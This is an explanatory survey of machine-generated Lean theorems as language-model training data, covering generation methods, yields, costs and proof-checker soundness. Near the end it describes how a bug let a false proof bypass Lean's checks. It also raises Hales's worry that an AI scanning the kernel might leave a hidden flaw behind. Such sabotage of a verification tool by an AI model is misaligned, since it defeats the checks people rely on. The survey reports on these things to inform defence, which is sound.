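# Machine-Generated Mathematical Theorems as Training Data for Language Models

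## Background on formal theorems, proof checkers and training data

A machine-generated theorem is a mathematical statement produced by a computer program or a language model, with or without a checked proof. Researchers now produce millions of these theorems, mostly in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Careful mathematical text is scarce, so some researchers want to add machine-generated theorems to the text they use to train language models. It is not yet known whether this helps, and the answer may depend on the kind of theorem, the stage of training and how success is measured.

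### Formal statements and proofs

A formal statement is a mathematical claim in a language with an exact grammar, so exact that a program can determine what would count as a proof of it. In a formal proof every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute in Berlin, uses a small example in its tutorial on Lean: the sum of two even numbers is even. On three lines, with different names and with a proof supplied, it looks like this:

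```
theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  exact Even.add hm hn
```

The word `theorem` introduces a statement with a proof, and `even_plus_even` is the theorem's name. The first bracket introduces two objects, *m* and *n*. The colon inside it means "of type", and ℤ stands for the integers, so the bracket reads "let *m* and *n* be integers". The next two brackets state the assumptions that *m* is even and *n* is even. The labels `hm` and `hn` are names for these assumptions, used later in the proof. The colon after the assumptions marks the conclusion, that *m* + *n* is even. The sign `:=` means "and here is the proof", and `by` means that the proof is written in tactics, which are commands that build a proof. The only tactic here is `exact`, which supplies a finished argument. That argument is `Even.add`, a theorem from Mathlib, the community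 library of formal mathematics in Lean, applied to the two assumptions.

A proof assistant is software for writing statements and proofs of this kind and checking them. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, is the usual choice for machine-generated theorems. Other proof assistants include Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath. Lean turns every proof into a proof term, a fully explicit expression in its underlying logic. In that logic a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of type integer. `Even.add` works like a function that takes proofs that two numbers are even and returns a proof that their sum is even. If the last line of the example were `exact Even.add hm hm`, it would supply a proof that *m* + *m* is even. Lean would reject that proof because it has the wrong type, even though *m* + *m* is even.

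A program called the kernel makes this comparison. Lean FRO, the non-profit organization that develops Lean, says in its manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, that the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot make the system unsound. Tactics can be arbitrarily complex because the kernel still checks their output. Rocq Prover also separates a small trusted core from a large untrusted remainder. This design is what matters most for machine-generated mathematics, because proofs from people, search programs and language models all go through the same check.

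Lean's kernel checks only whether a theorem's proof is valid. Lean FRO's guidance, *Validating a Lean Proof*, treats what the theorem's statement means as a separate question. The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting. The example above passes even though it only repeats a Mathlib theorem under a new name.

Not every "Lean theorem" in a dataset comes with a proof. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the ZIB tutorial ends its version of the example with it. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) studies models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, and all their outputs end in `by sorry`. When such a statement compiles, Lean has checked only its syntax and types. A false statement such as 1 = 2 would compile in the same way, with a warning.

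Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one. The Mathlib library dates from 2017 and has 770 contributors. On Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public benchmark of independent proof checkers, the fastest checker listed checked the entire library in 63 seconds. A generator can therefore be useful even if most of its proofs are wrong, as long as a checker discards the failures.

### The supply of formal mathematics

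*Alchemy* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 110,657 theorems in its copy of Mathlib. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, August 2026), a talk, gave 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions and noted that many are automatically generated. An undated copy of the library's own counter, the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, lists 220,675 theorems. Mathlib has clearly grown, but part of the difference may come from counting rules, so it would be risky to conclude from these figures that the library more than doubled in two years.

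Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes a mathematical corpus of 55 billion tokens, of which 285.6 million, about half of one percent, were Lean code. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 133 billion tokens extracted from 101 million documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, even though mathematics makes up less than 1% of that archive. This corpus is roughly 470 times the size of the Lean code in the 2023 collection. If human-written Lean has tripled since then, the ratio is still over 150.

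Theorem generators can produce many times more theorems than Mathlib contains, but their output is still tiny compared with web mathematics. Wu and colleagues turned their 110,657 theorems into 6,326,649 by systematic rewriting. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) describes LeanNavigator, a program that produced 4.7 million theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gives the total size of LeanNavigator's theorems as about 1 billion tokens, which is some 210 tokens each. At that length, it would take more than 600 million theorems to equal Nemotron-CC-Math.

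Formal corpora can reach web scale when they include more than theorems. The Lean corpus in *OProver* (2026) has 51.8 billion tokens, counting prompts and the model's written reasoning as well as Lean code.

Machine-written Lean code has become abundant in 2026. Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its Claude models wrote in 11 days. The proof runs to 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib. In an accompanying document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and adds that most of the text is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The slow pace of human writing therefore limits the supply of formal mathematics less than it used to, but formal mathematics that people have selected, generalized and organized is as scarce as before.

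### Formal, semi-formal and informal text

Machine-written mathematics comes in forms that differ in how much of the text a program can check.

Formal text is code in a proof assistant: statements, and usually proofs. The LeanNavigator theorems belong here, as does the Fermat proof.

Semi-formal text is structured or templated text tied to a formal object. A common example is a Lean statement paired with an English sentence. *Lean-ing on Quality* (2025) describes producing such pairs by having a model translate existing Lean code into English. Wu and colleagues use a different template, which puts the current proof state between one pair of markers and the next tactic between another. Lean can check the formal half of a Lean-English pair, but no automatic check guarantees that the English half has the same meaning.

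Informal text is mathematics in ordinary prose and notation, and it accounts for most of the machine-written mathematics now in pretraining. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a language model for mathematics whose corpus of 346 billion tokens includes synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and conversations between teachers and students. About 40% of the corpus's filtered web pages are also synthetic rewrites. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 67.4 billion tokens of web mathematics that a language model had selected and rewritten. Some text is hard to classify as human-written or machine-written. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran every one of their web pages through Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to remove clutter, put formulas into one notation and correct typographical errors, but few people would call the result machine-generated.

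Because of these differences, evidence about one form has limited bearing on another. For example, a gain from synthetic textbooks is no evidence that Lean theorems would help, and their error rate is weak evidence about proofs that a kernel has accepted.

### Stages of training

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. The pretraining corpus in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) holds about 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, source code and mathematics. Continual pretraining trains an already pretrained model in the same way on a new corpus. Post-training covers the later stages: fine-tuning on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for successful ones. Post-training datasets can be much smaller than pretraining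 corpora. The study of translation into Lean mentioned above used 20,000 examples for fine-tuning.

Authors do not always use these names consistently. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues call their tests pretraining experiments, but they did continual pretraining. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 or 300 billion, 30% of them from the mathematical dataset under test. After the longer run, the model with their corpus scored 44.2 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, against 34.6 for the same model with an earlier web corpus, FineMath-3+. Because both training mixes contained the same proportion of web mathematics, the experiment is good evidence that the quality of mathematical text matters late in training, but it gives no direct evidence about the value of formal theorems or the effect of training on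 such text from the start.

A result from one training stage may fail at another because each stage uses theorems differently. Onda and colleagues had a language model write Lean statements without proofs, then used a set of them in reinforcement learning. A prover attempted each statement and received a reward of 1 for a successful proof and 0 for a failure. They acknowledge that statements that can't be proved automatically may be false. A false statement does little harm in reinforcement learning, because every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from it, so only computing time is wasted. But if the same statement is in a pretraining corpus, the model learns to imitate it.

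Pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in how much of the data theorems can make up. A billion tokens of theorems would be about 0.01% of a pretraining corpus the size of Mellum2's, whereas a fine-tuning set can consist entirely of theorems. Studies of provers usually measure success by the number of theorems a specialized model can prove, while a pretraining corpus has to serve a model with many uses.

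Some experiments combine training stages. Wu and colleagues continually pretrained their models on Mathlib and its rewritten variants, then fine-tuned them on individual proof steps. They report a gain of 4.70 percentage points on LeanDojo, a benchmark of theorems from Mathlib. Readers cannot tell from this figure alone how much each stage contributed.

### Generating, checking and training again

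Many systems produce theorems in a loop that starts from a seed, such as Mathlib or a collection of competition problems. A conjecturer, which may be a separate model or the prover in another role, proposes new statements. The prover attempts them, and a verifier, usually Lean, accepts or rejects each attempt. The developers add the accepted proofs to the training data and retrain the prover, which then retries statements it failed to prove before. When the set of problems stays the same and only the solutions accumulate, researchers call the procedure expert iteration.

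During training, OProver adds newly verified proofs to its corpus, along with records of how the prover repaired failed ones. LeanConjecturer gives the statements that pass its filters back to the generating model as examples for the next round, without retraining that model. Onda and colleagues also describe an earlier system, the Self-play Theorem Prover, in which one model both proposes and proves statements, and learns to propose ones it can barely prove.

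The verifier distinguishes this loop from a model simply training on its own output, because it adds outside information about whether each attempt works. But checking validity doesn't make the theorems more varied. Onda and colleagues note that the Self-play Theorem Prover's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the seeds are diverse.

### Three claims about generated theorems

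The case for and against training on machine-generated theorems rests on three claims:

- **Generated theorems add something useful to a corpus.** The direct test is to train two models alike, with equal computing budgets, one with the theorems and one with other text in their place.
- **Generated theorems can contaminate tests and corpora.** Benchmark contamination occurs when training data contain test problems or close equivalents, which inflates scores. Corpus contamination is the entry of false, mistranslated or unlabeled machine-written mathematics into training data.
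- **Repeated training on generated theorems degrades models.** The usual name for this is model collapse, which authors define in different ways; broadly, a model loses quality or variety as it trains on model output.

All three could be true together, and they are hard to separate in experiments. A generator that starts from Mathlib may produce a near copy of a test theorem that also comes from Mathlib. Training on the copy raises the test score, and an experimenter who overlooks it will mistake contamination for usefulness. A prover may also solve more problems each round while its conjectures become less varied, and a single score would show the improvement but not the loss of variety.

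Standard precautions against training on test questions offer only partial protection. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used numerical representations of texts to compare every document in their corpus with the questions and answers of four benchmarks. They removed any document with a similarity above 0.9, which was less than 0.002% of the total. The filter was built for web pages, and it may miss a Lean theorem equivalent to an English test question because the two may look nothing alike.

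## Generation runs: how theorems are produced and at what yield

Researchers generate theorems in five main ways. They deduce them from axioms, alter theorems that people have already proved, translate existing problems into a formal language, ask a language model to invent new statements, or have teams of AI agents formalize published research. Few developers report both how much of their output passes checking and what it cost to produce. The acceptance rates they publish are hard to compare, because some are based on every attempt and others only on candidates that had already passed an earlier test.

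### Deduction from axioms

The most direct way to generate theorems is to start from axioms and apply rules of inference. If the rules are sound, each statement they produce is a theorem, and the recorded steps are its proof.

Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues built a generator of this kind at DeepMind (*Learning To Prove From Synthetic Theorems*, 2020). It works with clauses, statements such as "*A* or *B* or not *C*", and combines them using a rule called resolution, which applies when one clause contains the negation of a part of the other. From "*A* or *B*" and "not *A* or *C*", resolution derives "*B* or *C*". The generator picks a possible resolution at random, then repeatedly picks another that uses the clause it has just derived, and stops after ten steps. The last clause becomes the theorem. The team took ten sets of axioms, on subjects such as geometry and group theory, from TPTP (Thousands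 of Problems for Theorem Proving), a standard library for testing automated provers. They generated 25,000 training theorems from each set.

Because the steps are random, the output contains many more easy theorems than difficult ones. Aygün and colleagues had a basic prover attempt the generated theorems, then trained small neural networks to predict which clauses would end up in a proof. Guided by the better of two network designs, the prover solved 326 of 606 human-written TPTP problems, compared with 255 without guidance. Of the 351 problems the basic prover couldn't solve, it solved 77 with this network and 45 with a network of the same design trained on human-written problems. But the human-written training set was far smaller, because it contained only problems the basic prover could already solve. The experiment is evidence that a large set of generated theorems can be better training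 data than a much smaller set of human-written ones, but it didn't compare sets of equal size.

AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system for olympiad geometry, used deduction at a much larger scale. Its developers used a specialized deduction engine to construct statements and proofs from scratch. According to *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the system's language model trained on 100 million synthetic theorems and, together with the engine, solved 25 of 30 olympiad-level problems. To reach this scale, it relied on a formal system that covers only part of geometry and can't handle geometric inequalities, for example.

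*Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) replaced random steps with a systematic search. It used E, an established automated prover that normally looks for a proof of a given statement, but gave it no statement to prove. In this mode, called saturation, E combines the axioms in every way its rules allow, adds the resulting clauses to the set and repeats the process with the larger set. The clauses multiply so fast that in practice a time limit ends the run. E also records which clauses each new clause came from, so the output is a large graph of interlocking proofs.

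Many of the derived clauses are trivial, redundant or unwieldy, so a second program, AGInTRater, scores each one for interest. Long formulas lose points. A clause gains points if its symbols rarely occur together in the axioms, and if a large share of the clauses derived from it are themselves interesting. Quesnel and Sileo kept the top scorers in each subject and at each depth of proof. They acknowledge that the score is a heuristic and do not claim that it matches what mathematicians find interesting. All the clauses are valid, but the yield of interesting ones is unknown because they don't report how many clauses E derived or how many survived the filter. They also don't report how much computing they used.

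The surviving theorems were used to build three kinds of exercise for language models. In the first, the model is given a theorem and a list of premises and must determine whether the premises are enough to prove it. The generator starts with premises that are enough, then adds, removes or replaces some of them. Vampire, another automated prover, establishes the correct answer.

One of these theorems is that if a set *A* is contained in a set *B*, then *A* and the complement of *B* have no element in common. The exercise lists four premises, two of them unrelated to the theorem. The other two concern an element *x*, chosen so that if *A* and the complement of *B* share any element, they share *x*. One implies that if *A* is contained in *B*, then *x* is in *B*. The other is that *x* is not in *B*. So if *A* is contained in *B*, a shared element leads to a contradiction, and the correct answer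 is "true".

The second kind of exercise mixes the premises of a theorem with irrelevant ones from the same subject, and the model must pick out the smallest set that is enough to prove the theorem. The third presents all the clauses of a proof in shuffled order. For each derived clause, the model must name the two clauses it follows from. An answer that doesn't form a possible proof graph scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of steps that Vampire confirms.

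Quesnel and Sileo tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 3,000 of these exercises, with reasoning effort set to low. Across all tasks, the full GPT-5 averaged 93% at the easiest level and 44% at the hardest. The smallest version, GPT-5-nano, fell from 65% to 35%. Rebuilding proofs was the hardest task, and the smaller models failed at it almost completely. The averages are a rough guide, since a model can get true-or-false questions right by guessing.

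They also gave several models more time on the hardest proofs, and concluded that current models have a basic deficit in planning structured arguments. An example in their appendix contradicts this. On a topology proof with 16 clauses, GPT-5 at high effort found all 18 links between clauses without a mistake, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 each missed some. The low scores in the main test may therefore reflect how little the models reasoned. All of these models date from 2025, and none of them trained on the exercises. Quesnel and Sileo leave it to future work to train models on the exercises and test whether the skill carries over to ordinary mathematical problems.

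### Mutation of known theorems

Forward deduction is harder in Lean, whose logic is much richer. Wu and colleagues judged that building theorems from scratch, as AlphaGeometry does, would take a great deal of specialized engineering. Their system, Alchemy, starts from theorems in Mathlib and changes one part of each with one of two Lean tactics, `rw` or `apply`. `rw` replaces an expression with an equal or equivalent one. If *P* is known to imply *Q*, `apply` reduces the task of proving *Q* to proving *P*.

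Their example starts from a simple fact about inequalities. The first line below is the original theorem, and the other two are its variants. The notation exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*.

```
seed:   a + b > c + d,  m > 0   ⟹  m(a + b) > m(c + d)
rw:     a + b > c + d,  m > 0   ⟹  exp(m(a + b)) > exp(m(c + d))
apply:  a > c,  b > d,  m > 0   ⟹  m(a + b) > m(c + d)
```

The `rw` variant changes the conclusion using the theorem that *x* > *y* exactly when exp(*x*) > exp(*y*). The `apply` variant replaces an assumption with two conditions that guarantee it, using the theorem that *a* > *c* and *b* > *d* together imply *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*.

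Neither variant requires a search for a proof. For the `rw` variant, the original proof establishes *m*(*a* + *b*) > *m*(*c* + *d*), and one rewriting step adds the exponentials. For the `apply` variant, a new opening step derives *a* + *b* > *c* + *d* from the new assumptions, and the original proof completes the argument. The example also shows how little a variant can add. The `rw` variant restates the original, and the `apply` variant is a special case that excludes values the original covers, such as *a* = 5, *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3.

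Most of the computation goes into finding which known theorems can alter which others. A program took each Mathlib theorem in turn and tried the tactics with the other theorems available to it, so the work grows with the square of the library's size. The `rw` search took 14 days on 4,096 processor cores and found 5,081,544 workable alterations. The `apply` search took 7 days on 2,048 cores, with a limit of one hour per theorem, and found 9,483,504. Writing out the new statements and proofs then took about an hour on 24 cores.

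Lean accepted 56% of the `rw` candidates and 37% of the `apply` candidates, for a total of about 6.2 million new theorems. Each candidate came from an alteration that Lean had already carried out successfully, so the share of all attempted combinations that led to a theorem must be far lower. Most of the rejected candidates were probably not false. The program made them by editing the text of existing theorems, which produces errors when names clash or when a number needs converting from one type to another. Wu and colleagues attribute the acceptance rates mainly to this method and expect a more careful one to raise them.

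The two searches took about 1.7 million core-hours in total, or about 17 core-minutes per new theorem. Each accepted `rw` variant took about half an hour of core time, and each accepted `apply` variant about six minutes. These figures exclude the final check, which ran on 2,048 cores. LeanDojo, the software that connected the program to Lean, accounted for much of the computing time because it needs so much memory that each eight-core machine could not run several jobs at once.

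The run also produced less new material than the number of theorems suggests. For fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues extracted the proof steps that the variants had introduced and removed repeated uses of the same known theorem. This left about 30,000 steps for each tactic, compared with more than 200,000 from Mathlib itself. By this strict measure, the run increased the number of distinct proof steps by at most 30%, although it increased the number of theorems 57-fold. The variants could in principle have started another round, but Alchemy ran only once because the enlarged library was too large for the tools to handle.

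### Translation of existing problems

Autoformalization translates statements written by people into a formal language. DeepSeek-Prover (2024), a well-known early example, combined it with expert iteration. Wu and colleagues chose mutation partly because they considered this approach too expensive. They also note that it is limited by the problems collected and the translating model's abilities.

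NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Math-Proofs* documents a later run step by step. The problems came from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a math competition site, and from the question-and-answer sites Math StackExchange and MathOverflow. NVIDIA selected problems that require a proof and removed duplicates and any questions that appear in popular benchmarks. This cleaning removed about 40% of the original collection and left about 580,000 problems.

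An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then translated each problem into a Lean statement. Each statement had to compile in Lean and match the original problem. To check the match, a language model translated the statement back into English, and a language-model judge compared the result with the original. If a statement failed either test, gpt-oss-120b received the error and tried again, for up to eight rounds. This produced about 550,000 statements, covering nearly 95% of the problems.

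Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that specializes in Lean proofs, tried to prove these statements. Under the published settings, it makes four independent attempts at each statement, with up to eight rounds of correction per attempt. NVIDIA collected about 900,000 records of reasoning that end in a proof Lean accepted. Since there are more proofs than statements, some statements have several. NVIDIA does not report how many statements have no proof, so the success rate of this stage is unknown. It also does not report how much computing the stage used.

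The 95% rate for translation is higher than Alchemy's rates, but it rests on a more forgiving test, because a language model rather than a proof assistant judged whether each statement had the right meaning. NVIDIA acknowledges that some translations replace Mathlib's definitions with trivial placeholders. In its example, the translation defines its own notion of continuity as a property that always holds. Lean will accept theorems about this notion, but they have nothing to do with continuity.

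The final collection also leans toward problems these two models can handle. A problem that gpt-oss-120b cannot translate never reaches the prover, and a statement that Goedel-Prover cannot prove contributes no proof. NVIDIA did not try to balance the collection by difficulty. It used the collection as post-training data to fine-tune its Nemotron-Nano-v3 model.

### Statements invented by a language model

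A language model can also write new statements, which removes the need for a collection of problems. LeanConjecturer generates statements in Lean, and a separate prover handles the proofs. Song and colleagues used one model to generate statements and proofs together.

One team had written a library of 260 plane geometry theorems for Lean and needed training examples for a prover that would use it. The team prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro 5,000 times, each time giving it five theorems drawn at random from the library, along with guidelines and examples, and asking for a new theorem with a proof. Lean accepted 89% of the statements as well formed, but only 14% of the submissions had a proof that passed. This yielded about 700 theorems, nearly three times the size of the original library.

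About 3,750 submissions therefore had a well-formed statement and a faulty proof. Each of these statements may be false, or it may be true and badly proved. Song and colleagues used them as practice problems for reinforcement learning, and the prover's success rate on them rose from 12.5% to 40%. An average success rate can't exceed the share of statements that are provable, so if the 40% covers the whole set, at least 1,500 of the statements are theorems. The 14% figure thus reflects the weakness of Gemini's proofs as much as the quality of its statements, and a stronger prover would raise the yield from the same 5,000 prompts.

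A pass is also weaker evidence of correctness in LeanGeo than in Mathlib, because LeanGeo leaves steps that a human reader would find obvious to cvc5, a separate program for solving logical constraints. Lean's kernel can in principle recheck cvc5's reasoning, but Song and colleagues had not yet solved the technical problems they ran into with this.

The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, since a library of 260 theorems offers about 9.5 billion different selections of five. But the same model answers every prompt, and its preferences may matter more than the variety of the prompts. Quesnel and Sileo argue that language models favor familiar structures because they learned from human mathematics, and that deduction produces stranger ones. They offer no measurements to support this, but the worry is reasonable for any generator of this type. Some developers respond by training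 the conjecturer along with the prover.

### Agents that formalize research mathematics

In 2026, teams of AI agents began to formalize whole research proofs, including all the definitions and intermediate results they depend on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes one such run, in which dozens of copies of Claude collaborated through Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem statement to the ones its proof relies on, so agents can see what still needs proving and work on different parts at the same time. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and keeps a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

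Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, so they could waste days trying to prove a false one. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before work on it began, and Anthropic reports that this exposed several false statements early. People occasionally set priorities, but they wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run apart from the one-line statement of the goal. The agents did build on earlier human work, using Mathlib and adapting 106 files from two existing projects on Fermat's Last Theorem.

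The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof. Counting the supporting lemmas as well, the figure is about 11,000 per result. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in total, and the final proof uses nearly all of them. That share excludes attempts that Lean rejected, so it is not an acceptance rate. Anthropic has published the whole proof on GitHub.

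Axiom Math ran a larger project on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, with a result of about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations, which include definitions and theorems. Their code is also public. The agents drew on 715 papers and books, and the project exposed a problem in one published argument, so the formal proof takes a different route there.

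Nine days later the company released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a library of about 16 million lines that people and AI agents can import into new proofs. A tag links each declaration to the corresponding passage in the original. The library could therefore supply many pairs of formal and ordinary mathematics, provided that each declaration means the same thing as the passage it is linked to.

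These three projects appeared within about three months and contain some 72 million lines, while Mathlib has fewer than 2.6 million. If a line of Lean averages 10 to 20 tokens, they total 0.7 to 1.4 billion tokens, which is similar to the output of LeanNavigator but at most about 1% of Nemotron-CC-Math. Some of this is generated boilerplate, including about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines in the Fermat proof. The rest has a structure that mutated theorems lack, because the agents wrote each result to prove something larger.

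Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources. Researchers at Anthropic took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) using three personal Claude subscriptions.

### What limits each route

The table sets the main runs side by side. The percentages have different bases, so each one states what it is a share of.

| Route | Run | Output | Share accepted | Reported cost |
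|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Quesnel and Sileo | 3,000 test exercises | All derived clauses valid; share kept by the filter unknown | None given |
| Mutation | Wu and colleagues | 6.2 million new theorems | 56% and 37% of workable alterations | 1.7 million core-hours for the search |
| Translation | NVIDIA | 550,000 statements, 900,000 proofs | 95% of problems translated | None given |
| Invention | Song and colleagues | About 700 theorems | 14% of submissions | 5,000 prompts |
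| Agents | Anthropic | 29,511 theorems | – | 6 billion output tokens, 11 days |
| Agents | Axiom | 43.1 million lines | – | 24 days, dozens of agents |

For deduction, choosing which theorems to keep is a bigger problem than computing power. More computing power produces more clauses, all of them valid, but the quality of the collection depends on the filter. Quesnel and Sileo propose returning the most interesting theorems to E as new axioms. This would take the search deeper, but it would also compound any flaw in the filter's criteria for what is interesting.

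Computing power and the choice of tactics both limit mutation. Doubling the number of starting theorems roughly quadruples the search, unless the program can rule out most combinations in advance. With only `rw` and `apply`, every variant is one step from a theorem somebody has already proved. Wu and colleagues list this lack of variety among the weaknesses of their data.

Translation depends on the supply of human-written problems. Even NVIDIA's three large sources yielded only 580,000 problems after cleaning. A developer can collect more proofs of the same statements, but new statements require new sources. Agents have greatly expanded the supply by making research papers and textbooks usable. The formal version of the Stacks Project has more than 2,000 lines of Lean for each page of the original, and the mathematical literature contains far more pages than any agent has formalized. The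 cost of running the models is now the main constraint on translation.

A language model can invent statements with little compute and without human-written problems, so the main limit is the range of statements it tends to produce. Ten times as many prompts will produce more theorems, but perhaps not many more kinds of theorem.

Combining the routes could ease some of these limits. Wu and colleagues suggest using mutation to expand collections of translated problems, and the new libraries written by agents would provide far more starting material than Mathlib did. But the computing time for Alchemy's search would rise much faster than the number of theorems. If half of the 2.05 million declarations in the classification project were theorems, Alchemy would have over nine times as many theorems to start from, and the same search would need roughly 86 times as much computing time, or nearly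 150 million core-hours.

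## Audits of correctness: what a proof checker certifies and what it misses

A machine-generated theorem can go wrong in four ways, and a proof checker such as Lean tests for only one of them. The proof may be invalid, which is what Lean checks. The checker may be unsound and accept an invalid proof. The statement may be vacuous, which means it is true only because its assumptions can never all hold. Or the statement may be unfaithful, with a different meaning from the ordinary-language statement it is supposed to translate. This last problem affects only translations, because a theorem that a program deduced from axioms has no original statement to match.

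### Two examples in Lean

Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```
theorem below_zero (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 := by
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)

theorem three_minus_five : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := by
  rfl
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) start at 0. The first theorem assumes that a natural number *n* is less than 0 and concludes that *n* is 7. `Nat.not_lt_zero` is the library theorem that no natural number is less than 0, and `absurd` derives any conclusion from two contradictory facts. The same proof would work if the conclusion were *n* = 8 or Fermat's Last Theorem, so the theorem is vacuous.

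The second theorem is true because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean must give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. The tactic `rfl` proves the theorem by computing both sides and comparing them. The theorem is still an unfaithful translation of an ordinary equation about 3 and 5. Lean would reject it if ℕ were replaced with the integers ℤ, where the difference is −2.

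The same convention can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, *a* − *b* + *b* always equals *a* for ordinary numbers, but for natural numbers in Lean it equals 5 when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5.

### The Lean flaws of summer 2026

Unsoundness is in principle the worst of the four problems, because a checker that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept any statement. Lean's developers fixed several such flaws in July and August 2026.

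Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

The next flaw was more serious. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found a genuine counterexample. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

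de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the kernel's handling of certain nested data types, where some arguments escaped type checking. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the flaw, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the bad argument. The false proof got around that stage by sending its definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on July 28, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

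Nanoda did not have this flaw. It accepted the file because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had already fixed. A false proof therefore needed two different bugs to pass both checkers. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's flaw because its code for these data types is a port of the official code. A second checker adds protection only to the extent that its code was written independently of the first. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean, and promises investment in more testing and more independent checkers.

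The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on August 10, lists twelve repairs and precautions in this area. Five fix definite soundness problems, and two of those could affect users of Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describe Comparator as a judge. One file contains a challenge, with `sorry` marking each missing part, and a second file supplies those parts. In the slides' example, the challenge is to give a number and prove that it is greater than 37, and the solution gives 38.

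A flaw outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a very short proof of the theorem. A bug in a low-level text-handling routine caused this and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers have since patched it.

Lean Kernel Arena tests independent checkers on good and bad proofs. On its *sonanoda* page, an experimental variant of nanoda rejects all 49 unsound tests and accepts 100 of the 102 sound ones. For anyone filtering generated theorems, missing a few good proofs is better than accepting bad ones, since losing those few does little harm.

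Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, discussed Lean's reliability in an October essay, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么?* (2026), a Chinese press article about the essay, Hales asks how anyone could show that an AI system used to scan the kernel for flaws had not left a hidden one behind. Independent checkers are a partial answer, because one checker would normally reject a false proof that exploits a hidden flaw in another. A mathematical proof that the kernel follows Lean's logic would be a better answer. The lean4lean project is working on such a proof, but de Moura notes that its consistency proof does not yet cover the family of data types involved in the Collatz case.

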